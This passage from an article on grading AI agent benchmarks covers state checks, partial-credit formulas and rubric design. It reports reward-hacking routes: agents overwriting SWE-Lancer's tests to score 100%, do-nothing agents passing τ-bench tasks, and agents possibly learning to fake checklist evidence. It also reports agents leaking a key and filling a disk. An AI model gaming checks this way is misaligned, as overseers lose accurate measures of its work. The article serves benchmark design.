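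An *end-to-end test* runs the whole application as a user would, for example by logging in, filling in a form and checking what appears on the screen. It can catch faults that arise only when the parts work together. However, it has to cover every branch of the user's workflow, and its result may depend on timing. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, uses fixed waiting times in its tests, so a correct solution could fail on a slow machine.

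SWE-Lancer had a worse problem, because an agent could overwrite its tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but replacing a file in the archive did not require the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs. Any kind of test is vulnerable to this if the agent can overwrite it.

### Comparing the final state

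For tasks that change a database, a file system or an application, the grader can compare the final state with a target. The evaluation harness can create the target by replaying the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database. It then compares this copy with the agent's database field by field, as *SENTINEL* (2026) describes for a set of banking tasks.

This check is unreliable when the target is the same as the starting state, because an agent can pass by doing nothing. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. If it also prints the database, it passes 40% and 9.6%. On the airline tasks, both agents beat the 35.2% that Yao and colleagues reported for their best agent. Both also pass the same tasks on every run, so requiring success in every one of several trials does not lower their scores.

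State checks produce false fails when a task has several valid end states and the target allows only one. *SENTINEL* replayed 2,572 failed trials on the banking tasks and found that some tasks were impossible for any correct agent to pass, because the target either contradicted the policy and the customer's instructions or depended on a choice they left open.

Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they left out the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 agents passed in all five trials rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of the increase was inevitable because they began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. Even so, the faulty tasks made capable agents' scores too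 low, although an agent that does nothing scores too high on the same 50 tasks.

Designers also have to decide how much of the state to compare. The checks in OSWorld and WebArena cover only the parts relevant to the task, so they would not detect it if an agent also deleted an unrelated file. BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, instead compares entire objects when only a few fields matter, so a difference in punctuation can fail a correct trial. Vaghasiya and colleagues judged 40 of 200 BFCL verdicts to be wrong, though not all for this reason.

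A state check also assumes that the tools work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an exception in MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic health records. When an agent asks to change a record, the benchmark replies that the request "executed successfully", but no code makes the change, so an agent that reread the record would find it unchanged. The benchmark's designers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but the agent isn't told. The grader checks only the request, so the score shows whether an agent can write a correct one, which is still useful to know.

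### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected these and other lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025, on published reports of faults, and on their own experience as benchmark developers. The checklist has three parts:

- **Task validity.** Ten items cover the tools, the environment and the implementation. Besides clean starts and automatic reference solutions, they require, for example, that the agent has no access to the answers.
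- **Outcome validity.** The items depend on the type of check. Substring matching should handle negation, lists of possible answers and lucky guesses. Fuzz tests should cover edge cases and use inputs that affect the output. A state check should allow every valid end state, cover irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, and have a target that is hard to reach by trivial changes.
- **Reporting.** Thirteen items ask, for example, whether the developers publish their code, estimate the effect of known flaws, and report statistical uncertainty.

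A benchmark's score on each part is the percentage of applicable items it satisfies. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and published the scores on a companion website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 100 | 90 | 92 |
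| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | 46 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 67 | 80 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 50 | 80 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 50 | 100 | 31 |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 | 46 |
| WebArena | Website tasks | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Graphics-processor programs | 0 | 80 | 54 |

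Seven of the ten benchmarks have flaws in task validity, seven have flaws in outcome validity, and all ten have gaps in their reporting. Nine did not report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. This test is among the easiest for a developer to run, and it would have revealed that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench.

A low score points to specific faults in a benchmark, but a benchmark with a high score can still have serious ones. Every item counts equally, so SWE-Lancer gets 80 for task validity, although an agent could score 100% by replacing the tests. Many items also give credit for a precaution whether or not it worked. SWE-bench Verified gets full marks for task validity even though OpenAI's engineers later found 82 flawed tasks in it.

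Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair the website-attack benchmark CVE-Bench, which several of them had helped to build. One type of attack extracts information by making a database pause and measuring the delay. The original grader passed the agent if the command that causes a pause appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not executed it. This overstated success by 32.5 percentage points. Another repair stopped agents from contacting the forbidden server themselves, and success rates fell by 10 points.

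### How often a recorded failure is wrong

Most of the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured inflate scores. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that lower scores. They sampled 158 public transcripts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, choosing them from different agents and, in OSWorld, different applications. They used eight to calibrate their instructions and analysed the other 150.

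Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled each trial as a genuine failure, a checker error, a broken task or unclear, and labelled the cause of each genuine failure. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' answers, then labelled the 74 trials on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they had agreed. The human labels decided these 104 cases, with a majority vote where the groups differed. Dong and colleagues kept the models' shared label for the remaining 46 trials.

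An estimated 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrongly recorded, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4 to 22.0%. Checker errors accounted for 10.7% of the failures and broken tasks for 4.7%. WebArena, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
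|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The causes of error differ even where the error rates are the same. WebArena's answer matching rejected good answers, while AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that failed. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in business software, which may explain why no errors were found there. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks reliably. By the same statistical method, 0 errors in 24 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and 5 in 23 with a rate of about 10% to 42%.

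The overall figure also depends on who labels the trials and what evidence they see. On the 104 trials that all four annotators labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Without screenshots, the two models found 8 and 6 checker errors instead of 14 and 10. Still, the successes that Gan and colleagues recovered in their review amount to 8 to 11% of the recorded failures in each set-up, close to the 10.7% for checker errors here.

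Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, they could not detect false passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues checked both passes and failures on 112 τ²-bench tasks and found eight false failures and three false passes. In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return.

### A refund check, step by step

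An invented task shows how a state check can guard against both kinds of error. A customer used a credit card to buy a 40-dollar lamp and a 30-dollar kettle in one order. They also have a gift card with 10 dollars on it. They want to return the lamp and will accept the refund on either card, which the shop's policy allows.

**Accept every valid end state.** There are two. In one, the shop refunds 40 dollars to the credit card and the gift card stays at 10 dollars. In the other, the refund goes to the gift card, whose balance rises to 50 dollars. The designer creates a target database for each by carrying out the correct actions on a fresh copy. The agent passes if

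$$N(S_{\text{end}}) \in \{\,N(S_{\text{credit}}),\; N(S_{\text{gift}})\,\}$$

where $S_{\text{end}}$ is the final database, $S_{\text{credit}}$ and $S_{\text{gift}}$ are the two targets, and $N$ removes details that can differ between correct trials, such as the refund's ID number, its time and the wording of any note. Comparing whole states matters here. A grader that allowed either destination and, separately, either balance would pass an agent that refunded the credit card and also topped up the gift card, paying the customer twice.

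**The check also covers unintended changes.** Each target is a complete copy of the database, so the trial fails if the agent also refunds the kettle or changes the delivery address. The designer has to choose carefully what $N$ removes, because correct trials would fail over a leftover timestamp, while removing the entire customer record would hide the changed address.

**The target state should be one that trivial actions cannot reach.** Neither target matches the starting database, so an agent that does nothing fails. An agent that refunds everything also fails. A version of the task in which the return deadline has passed is harder to score, because the agent should refuse and the correct database is the unchanged one. One solution is a policy that requires agents to record each refusal with a reason, so that the target differs from the starting state. An agent that refused every request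 for the same reason could still pass, so the benchmark should also include the original task, which that agent would fail.

Before using the grader, the designer should confirm that the refund tool really changes the database, and then test the grader on end states with known verdicts:

| End state | Correct verdict | Fault revealed by the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $40 to the credit card, with an unusual note | Pass | The grader compares irrelevant text |
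| $40 to the gift card, balance now $50 | Pass | The grader accepts only one destination |
| No change | Fail | Doing nothing is enough |
| $40 to the credit card, gift card balance also $50 | Fail | The grader checks fields separately |
| $70 to the credit card | Fail | The grader checks only that a refund exists |
| $40 to the credit card, delivery address changed | Fail | The grader ignores side effects |

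Strict conditions like these may still reject some good work. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, that checks explicit conditions on the final state and uses a language model to judge only what code cannot check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 trials. In the other 19, it failed work that the experts had passed.

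## Giving credit for unfinished work

One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read a guide, collect receipts from an email inbox, match them to bank charges, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, and react to an email that arrives while it is working. Code can check the finished claim, but the designers still have to decide how to score an agent that gets everything right except one attachment. All-or-nothing scoring gives it 0, the same as an agent that never opened the guide.

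On long tasks, agents leave some of the work unfinished in most trials. Suppose a task has 27 conditions, about the average in *OSWORLD 2.0*, and an agent meets each one independently with probability $q$. It meets all of them with probability $q^{27}$. Raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the agent's errors, but its success rate rises only from 0.2% to 5.8%. On 108 such tasks, the agent would finish about six instead of none.

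Pass rates also fall to zero in real results. None of the models charted in *OSWORLD 2.0* finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. In the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of professional projects, OpenAI's Codex passed no tasks with either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Its average partial score was 0.0% with GPT-5.4 and 11.2% with GPT-5.5, a difference the pass rate does not show.

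### Formulas for partial credit

Most schemes start from checkpoints, which are conditions that each earn their own points. If checkpoint $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, and $c_i$ is 1 when the agent meets it and 0 otherwise, the weighted fraction is

$$f = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The all-or-nothing score is 1 if $f = 1$ and 0 otherwise. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests agents on *OSWORLD 2.0*, averages both over the $N$ tasks, with $s_t$ standing for the fraction earned on task $t$:

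$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_t = 1\}$$

Partial can never be lower than Binary, because a finished task adds the same amount to both.

TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark of office work in a simulated software company, combines the two in one number:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} f + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{f = 1\}$$

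An unfinished task therefore scores less than 0.5, however close the agent came to finishing it. Meeting the last checkpoint raises the score from just under 0.5 to 1.

Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, offers help as well as credit. The aim of each problem is to find a secret string called a flag, and the designers wrote a series of questions that lead to it. In an unguided run, the agent gets only the problem and has to find the flag. In a guided run, it gets the questions in order, and the last one asks for the flag. Guided runs produce two numbers, the share of problems in which the agent finds the flag and the average share of questions it answers:

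$$\text{subtask score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{k_t}{m_t}$$

where the agent answers $k_t$ of the $m_t$ questions in problem $t$. The questions give away much of the plan, so a guided score measures whether an agent can carry out the steps of an attack, not whether it can work out what they are.

Sun and colleagues most often use a gate followed by a quality score. In one of their manufacturing tasks, the agent writes instructions for a milling machine. The grader first simulates the machine and checks for collisions. If the tool hits something, the task scores 0. If not, the grader samples 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and measures how far they lie from the reference part:

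$$s = g \times \left(0.70\,p_{0.3} + 0.30\,p_{2.0}\right)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if there is no collision and 0 otherwise, and $p_{0.3}$ and $p_{2.0}$ are the shares of points within 0.3 and 2.0 millimetres of the reference. A point within 0.3 millimetres counts towards both shares and earns full credit, while a point 1 millimetre off earns 0.3. If 80% of points are within the narrow limit and 95% within the wide one, the part scores 0.845, or 0 if the tool would have crashed. (FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, calls its gates blockers.)

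Some work has no natural end. METR's RE-Bench sets problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster, and a faster version may always exist. It places each result $x$ on a scale between the starting code that the agent receives and a reference solution by an expert:

$$s = \max\left(0,\; \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{expert}} - x_{\text{start}}}\right)$$

An agent scores 0 if it changes nothing, 1 if it matches the expert, and more than 1 if it does better. The score depends considerably on the unit of $x$. Suppose the starting program takes 100 milliseconds, the expert's takes 10 and the agent's takes 20. The agent scores 0.89 on a scale of milliseconds saved, but 0.70 on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time counts equally. RE-Bench uses logarithms for its timed problems, which suits work where each further halving is about as hard as the one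 before.

### Two agents, two rankings

The choice of scoring formula can decide which agent ranks first. A hypothetical benchmark of expense claims awards 1 point for finding the receipts, 1 for opening the right form, 2 for entering the amounts, 2 for choosing the account codes, and 4 for submitting a correct claim. Agent A passes the first four checkpoints on every claim but never submits one. Agent B completes half the claims perfectly and does nothing on the rest.

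| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of checkpoints, unweighted | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weighted fraction | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Half for the fraction, half for completion | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.5 |

B's score is the same in every row because B never leaves a task half done, while A's score depends on how the designers credit unfinished work. If the weighted fraction makes up a share $\lambda$ of the score and completion makes up the rest, A scores $0.6\lambda$ and leads only when $\lambda$ is greater than five-sixths. TheAgentCompany uses a $\lambda$ of one-half, which puts B ahead.

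Either ranking can be right, depending on the user. An accounts clerk who checks and submits every claim anyway would probably prefer A, because it leaves a draft each time. An employee who wants the claims off their desk would prefer B, as long as they can tell which half of them B has completed.

### OSWorld 2.0's two scores

*OSWORLD 2.0* has 108 tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. Grading uses only the final state, so agents can meet the checkpoints in any order. Code checks most of them, and language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits its context. The checkpoints judged by language models account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any single task.

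Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6%, the best in the original tests, came with a partial score of 54.8%. These two figures are enough to work out how far it got on the tasks it did not finish. If $P$ is the partial score and $B$ the share of finished tasks, the average credit on an unfinished task is

$$u = \frac{P - B}{1 - B} = \frac{0.548 - 0.206}{1 - 0.206} \approx 0.43$$

The table applies the same formula to other agents and adds the score each would get under TheAgentCompany's formula. All figures are percentages.

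| Agent and reasoning effort | Finished | Partial | Credit on unfinished tasks | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 9.3 | 33.9 | 27 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, max | 8.3 | 41.5 | 36 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 36.89 | 68.92 | 51 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 33.33 | 73.11 | 60 | 53.2 |

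The order of each pair reverses between the first two columns. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are nearly tied on partial credit, but Opus 4.7 finishes about five more tasks in every hundred. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes this to Claude being better at turning progress into finished work. At medium effort, Sonnet 4.6 finished one more task than at maximum effort, but its partial score was 7.6 points lower. The partial score is surely the better guide for that pair, because a difference of one task in 108 could easily be luck.

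The Opus 5 results come from the public *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, hosted by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project. They illustrate the effect of the measure well but are weak evidence about the two effort settings. The leaderboard lists every Opus 5 setting twice without explanation, and in the other pair of entries for these two settings, xhigh leads on both measures. The entries may not cover the same tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives the high setting's 36.89%, but 38 out of 103 does. If five tasks are missing and were counted as failures, the high setting would drop to 35.2% and its lead would shrink to two tasks. *RSIAgent* follows this stricter convention, counting a task that failed during setup as zero in both of its averages.

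Partial credit also captures progress that completion rates miss. In a setting that allowed one action per step, raising Opus 4.7's limit from 300 to 500 steps increased its completion rate only from 13.0% to 13.9%, a difference of one task, while its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%.

As of early December 2026, Opus 5 at maximum effort leads the public leaderboard, with 44.33% of tasks finished and a partial score of 77.67%. A second entry for the same model and effort has 31.43% and 68.31%. The two entries differ by almost 13 points in finished tasks, far more than the high and xhigh settings do, so the leading score needs some caution. Steel, which runs a site that tracks agent scores, lists a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 41.7% and 77.9%. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that test, so the result does not show whether Fable 5.1 is better than Opus 5.

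Repairs to the tasks make old and new scores hard to compare, as they did with the first OSWorld. The developers publish numbered releases and advise comparing scores only within the same release. The June and August 2026 releases differ in tasks and grading. Some companies also report scores only for the tasks that run offline.

Readers also have to check which of the two measures a headline score uses. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's result as 72.6%, which Steel identifies as a partial score on the offline subset. Next to Opus 5's 44.33%, it would look like a large lead. Epoch AI charts the share of finished tasks and keeps partial scores in its data. Steel ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better when they finish few tasks. This is often true, but not for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

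Agents' Last Exam produces similar reversals. In its easiest tier, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of tasks and had a mean score of 64.7%. ALE-Claw, a simpler harness around the same model, passed fewer tasks (32.8%) but had a higher mean score (67.4%).

### Easy points

Some checkpoints require very little of what the benchmark is meant to measure. An agent that only finds the receipts and opens the form earns 20% on every expense claim. Designers can lower the weights of such steps, or rescale the scores so that this minimal agent gets 0, much as RE-Bench assigns 0 to its starting code. Agent A's lead over agent B on the weighted fraction came entirely from the first two steps, so rescaling would lower A's score from 0.6 to 0.5 and leave B's at 0.5, provided negative scores count as 0.

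Checkpoints can also be too loose. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the waypoints, a driving route through the same places earns credit. To find such loopholes, the *OSWORLD 2.0* team searched by hand, ran tests that coding agents wrote, and read transcripts. Reviewers also checked that checkpoints marked meaningful progress and that their weights were balanced. Both checks require judgment, and careful reviewers could well choose different weights.

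A gate is a basic requirement that an agent must meet but earns no points for meeting, which keeps it from collecting easy points. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, an agent reviews nine chest X-rays, each with two competing markings of a possible lung problem, and picks the better marking. Files with missing columns or invalid labels fail a gate. One agent produced files for all nine cases and scored 0.333. It had examined only a few images in detail and used rules of thumb for the rest.

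The agent's score may still include some luck, since random guessing would pick the right marking half the time. Guessing raises a partial-credit score more than an all-or-nothing score, because each lucky answer adds to the total. To pass the whole task by guessing, the agent would have to guess right all nine times.

A faulty gate does more harm than a faulty checkpoint because it takes away all the points instead of a few. If the collision check raised a false alarm, a perfect part would score 0. Designers therefore need to test gates at least as thoroughly as they test an all-or-nothing grader.

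### Checkpoints that assume a route

Like other checks on an agent's path, checkpoints on intermediate steps can penalise valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Grading the final state avoids most of this problem. An agent can pass one *OSWORLD 2.0* task either by clicking through the application or by editing the stored data directly, because both leave the same result. The grader can still detect damage from an unusual route. In a purchase-order task, for example, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

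Final-state grading cannot give credit for progress that does not show in the final state. An agent that has worked out every figure but not yet typed any of them gets the same score as one that has not started. Designers could add a checkpoint for an intermediate file, but that would again require agents to follow a particular route. As a compromise, they could award all the intermediate points automatically whenever the final result is correct, so that the intermediate checks affect only unfinished trials. An agent on an unexpected route might still get too little credit for a near miss, but it would never lose points on a task it had completed.

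### Checkpoints that depend on each other

A weighted fraction adds up checkpoints as if they were independent, but one mistake can cause an agent to fail several. If an agent reads the wrong amount from a receipt, the claim's line item, its total and the match with the bank statement may all be wrong. Another agent might make three unrelated mistakes and lose the same number of points.

The results in *OSWORLD 2.0* show that its checkpoints are far from independent. If Opus 4.8 had met each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints independently with probability 0.548, it would have finished about one task in 11 million, but it finished one in five. Successes cluster, partly because some tasks are easier than others and partly because one correct decision can satisfy many checkpoints.

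This affects a score's precision as well as its fairness. The benchmark has about 2,900 checkpoints, but they are not all independent evidence about an agent, so error estimates should treat the 108 tasks as the units. Splitting each checkpoint in two would double the number of checkpoints without adding information.

Designers can merge checkpoints that nearly always pass or fail together. They can also give credit for later steps that are correct apart from an earlier mistake carried forward, as a mathematics teacher does. Rubric trees make these dependencies explicit by counting some criteria only if others hold. Cybench's guided questions reduce the problem by giving an agent that misses an early step another place to resume.

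### Half-finished work and its value

The hardest objection to answer is that unfinished work may be useless to the user. For example, a reimbursement claim that is 60% complete will not be paid. A score of 60% also does not mean that the agent saved 60% of a person's time, because finding the error in a nearly correct claim can take longer than filling in a new one, especially when the agent has reported that the job is done.

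Unfinished work can also be worse than nothing. One agent in *OSWORLD 2.0* exposed a secret access key when it pushed a project to a shared code repository. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. The benchmark reports such side effects in a separate safety audit and does not lower the task score for them. Most partial-credit formulas have a minimum of 0, so an agent that causes harm scores no lower than one that does nothing. A gate can at least remove the points that a harmful trial would otherwise earn.

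Partial credit is much easier to defend as a measure of progress than of usefulness. Developers need to know whether a change to an agent helped, even if the agent still finishes nothing, and a ten-point rise in partial credit helps them judge that. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle their expense claims needs to know how often it completes the task, and would learn little from an average partial-credit score of 55%.

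Reporting both numbers serves both readers and takes almost no extra work, since the same checkpoints produce them. It also avoids having to defend a particular way of combining them. TheAgentCompany's formula gives Opus 5's xhigh setting a lead of 0.3 points, which hides that it was ahead on one measure and behind on the other. Publishing the points earned at each checkpoint would be better still, because readers could then choose their own weights.

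### Checklists for existing benchmarks

Many benchmarks have only a pass-or-fail grader, and writing checkpoints for hundreds of old tasks would take a lot of expert time. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) automate most of that work in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*. They wrote one set of rules for valid checklist items. A language model then used the rules to write each task's checklist from its instruction and official tests, without seeing any transcripts or reference solutions.

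Every item must quote the sentence in the instruction that it comes from and apply to any valid way of doing the task. A program rejects an item if the quotation is not in the instruction or if the item cites a test that does not exist. This produced 713 items for the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether written guides, called skills, help agents. The median task has eight items, and the official tests already cover 82.3% of the items.

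A second model reads a trial's transcript and marks each item yes, no or abstain. Only tool results and file contents count as evidence, so an agent can't earn an item by announcing that it has finished. The model abstains when the transcript does not show whether the agent met the requirement. The score leaves those items out:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes} + \text{no}} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{yes} + \text{no}}{\text{all items}}$$

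Suppose a ten-item checklist gets four yeses, one no and five abstentions. The score is 0.8 and the coverage is 0.5. Counting the abstentions as failures would lower the score to 0.4. In Qin and colleagues' data, that stricter rule separated passing from failing trials more clearly, but they rejected it because missing evidence is not evidence of failure. Under their rule, however, an agent that never displays its faulty output may get an abstention where one that displays it gets a no, so a high score with low coverage deserves little trust.

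The official test result is added only at the end, as one extra item in the score. Three trials of a spreadsheet task all failed the official tests, but the agents met three, five and nine of the nine requirements. With the official failure counted as a tenth item, the trials scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Qin and colleagues also report whether a trial has any violations, because it can score high despite a fatal mistake.

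This method revealed changes that pass rates had missed. In 879 pairs of trials, the agent failed both with and without a skill, so the pass rate showed no difference. The skill raised the score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Repeated scoring of the same trial varied by about 0.037, so many of these changes were probably more than grading noise.

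There is moderate evidence that these scores track real progress. Without access to the official result, a model using the checklist ranked a passing trial above a failing one 68.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% when the same model made a single overall judgment. Ties count as half, and guessing would give 50%. The confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. In a smaller test on 96 trials, the checklist scores matched people's preferences between two trials in 73.0% of cases, compared with 61.3% for the overall judgments.

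When Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive evidence for a checklist item with a plausible wrong value, the model still marked the item as met about 22% of the time. They warn that an agent trained to maximise checklist scores could learn to produce such false evidence.

Equal weights again let an agent earn much of its score from easy items. In one command-line task, the agent had to build a small Python package and serve it from a package index. It got the package's name, version, import and function right, but did not build a distributable file or start the server. It met four of six items and scored 0.67, although nobody could have installed the package from the server. The breakdown is more useful here than the score because it shows a developer what remains to be done.

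How well the checklist separates passing trials from failing ones depends largely on what the transcript contains. On Terminal-Bench, the checklist gave the passing trial a higher score than the failing one in 40 of 69 pairs, a lower score in two, and the same score in 27. On SWE-bench Verified, 58 of 74 pairs were tied, and the model abstained on 42.1% of items. In one tied pair, both agents met all three requirements in the bug report and scored 1.0, and only the official tests showed that one of the fixes did not work.

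## Writing rubrics for open-ended work

No program can confirm that an agent has replicated a research paper, that a maintainer would want its code, or that its criticism of a design is sound. An expert can judge these, but a single verdict such as "I would merge this" is hard for another expert to reproduce and doesn't show a developer what to fix. A rubric replaces that verdict with narrower criteria that code, a model or a person can grade one at a time. Whoever writes the rubric has to choose the criteria, weight them, and decide which are essential.

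### PaperBench's tree

In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing code from scratch. The agent submits its code with a script that reruns the experiments, and the evaluation harness runs that script on a fresh machine before grading. The team wrote each rubric with an author of the paper being replicated, who knows which results matter and which details the paper leaves out.

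The rubric is a tree. At the root is the whole judgment, that the agent has replicated the paper. Below it are the paper's main parts, and each part divides further until a criterion is narrow enough for a yes or a no. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these end points, or leaves, about 416 per paper. Some leaves ask whether the code implements something correctly, others whether the script actually ran it, and others whether the results agree with the paper's. A model grader marks each leaf 1 or 0. Every higher point $v$ in the tree then gets the weighted average of the points directly below it:

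$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, S(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

Suppose a paper proposes a new way to choose training images. Its rubric has three branches: the method (weight 2), the main experiment (weight 3), and an experiment that removes one part of the method to see what changes (weight 1).

| Branch | Leaf | Weight in branch | Grade | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Code for the new selection rule is correct | 1 | 1 | 16.7% |
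| Method | Code for the older rule it is compared with is correct | 1 | 1 | 16.7% |
| Main experiment | Training code is correct | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Main experiment | Training finishes on both datasets | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Main experiment | New rule wins by about the published margin | 2 | 0 | 25.0% |
| Removal experiment | The experiment runs | 1 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Removal experiment | Accuracy falls as published | 1 | 0 | 8.3% |

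The branches score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the root scores $(2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0)/6 = 0.58$. A leaf's share of the total is the product of the shares at each level. For example, the published margin is half of a branch that is half of the tree, so it is a quarter of the total.

One clear advantage of a tree over a flat list is that splitting a criterion doesn't give it more total weight. If the author splits the first leaf into five, the new leaves share its weight and the tree's score stays at 0.58. In a flat list with equal weights, the same split would raise the score from 0.57 to 0.73. Code is easier than results to break into many small criteria, so flat lists tend to give code too much weight.

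The example also has a weakness. The agent scores 0.58 without reproducing a single result, and few researchers would call that a replication.

PaperBench's original scores are now out of date. The best agent in its main comparison, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts.

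### FrontierCode's gates

Maintainers don't average a change's strengths and weaknesses when deciding whether to merge it, so neat formatting can't make up for a broken login page. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark that follows this logic. The paper cites METR's finding that maintainers often would not accept patches that pass the tests. More than 20 maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks from the 36 open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also defined what counts as mergeable in their own project.

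The rubrics cover six aspects of quality:

| Aspect | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Adds hidden tests to the project and runs them. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the agent's code |
| Regression safety | Runs a command that must finish without an error, to catch damage to existing functions |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Runs the project's build, formatting and style checks in the same way |
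| Test correctness | Runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed, by how much, and sometimes where within a file |
| Code quality | A model grader reads the change against a written question, and its score must reach a threshold |

Each criterion in FrontierCode is either a gate or a weighted non-gate. Failing a gate means the solution has a problem that would make the maintainer stop the review, which can be wrong behaviour, poor performance or a change that spreads too far. Non-gates cover qualities such as readability and type safety. A solution that clears every gate passes, and its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. A solution that misses any gate scores 0. FrontierCode reports both the pass rate and the average score, which can never exceed the pass rate.

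The check on the agent's tests reverses SWE-bench's fail-to-pass method by using the unrepaired code to grade the tests. A test that passes on the broken code cannot have detected the bug, but a failure is weaker evidence that it has. A test that always fails would pass this check, and so would one that calls a function missing from the old code, whatever else it tests. Running the tests on the repaired code too would rule out the test that always fails, but not the one that calls the new function.

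Scope limits take three forms. A list can name files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. Numerical caps can restrict the lines changed, the net growth or the number of files. If neither is precise enough, a language model judges whether the change stays within a given area, such as one function.

The adapted tests are meant to fix the overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified. A tool called mutagent has a language model patch the test environment, or the agent's code, until details such as function names and error wording match. Ordinary tests then determine whether the solution passes. A correct solution to the pylint task would therefore pass even if it did not name its function `get_annotation`. However, this creates a risk that wrong solutions pass, because a model that patches too much could remove the errors in behaviour that a test was meant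 to catch.

### When a working patch fails

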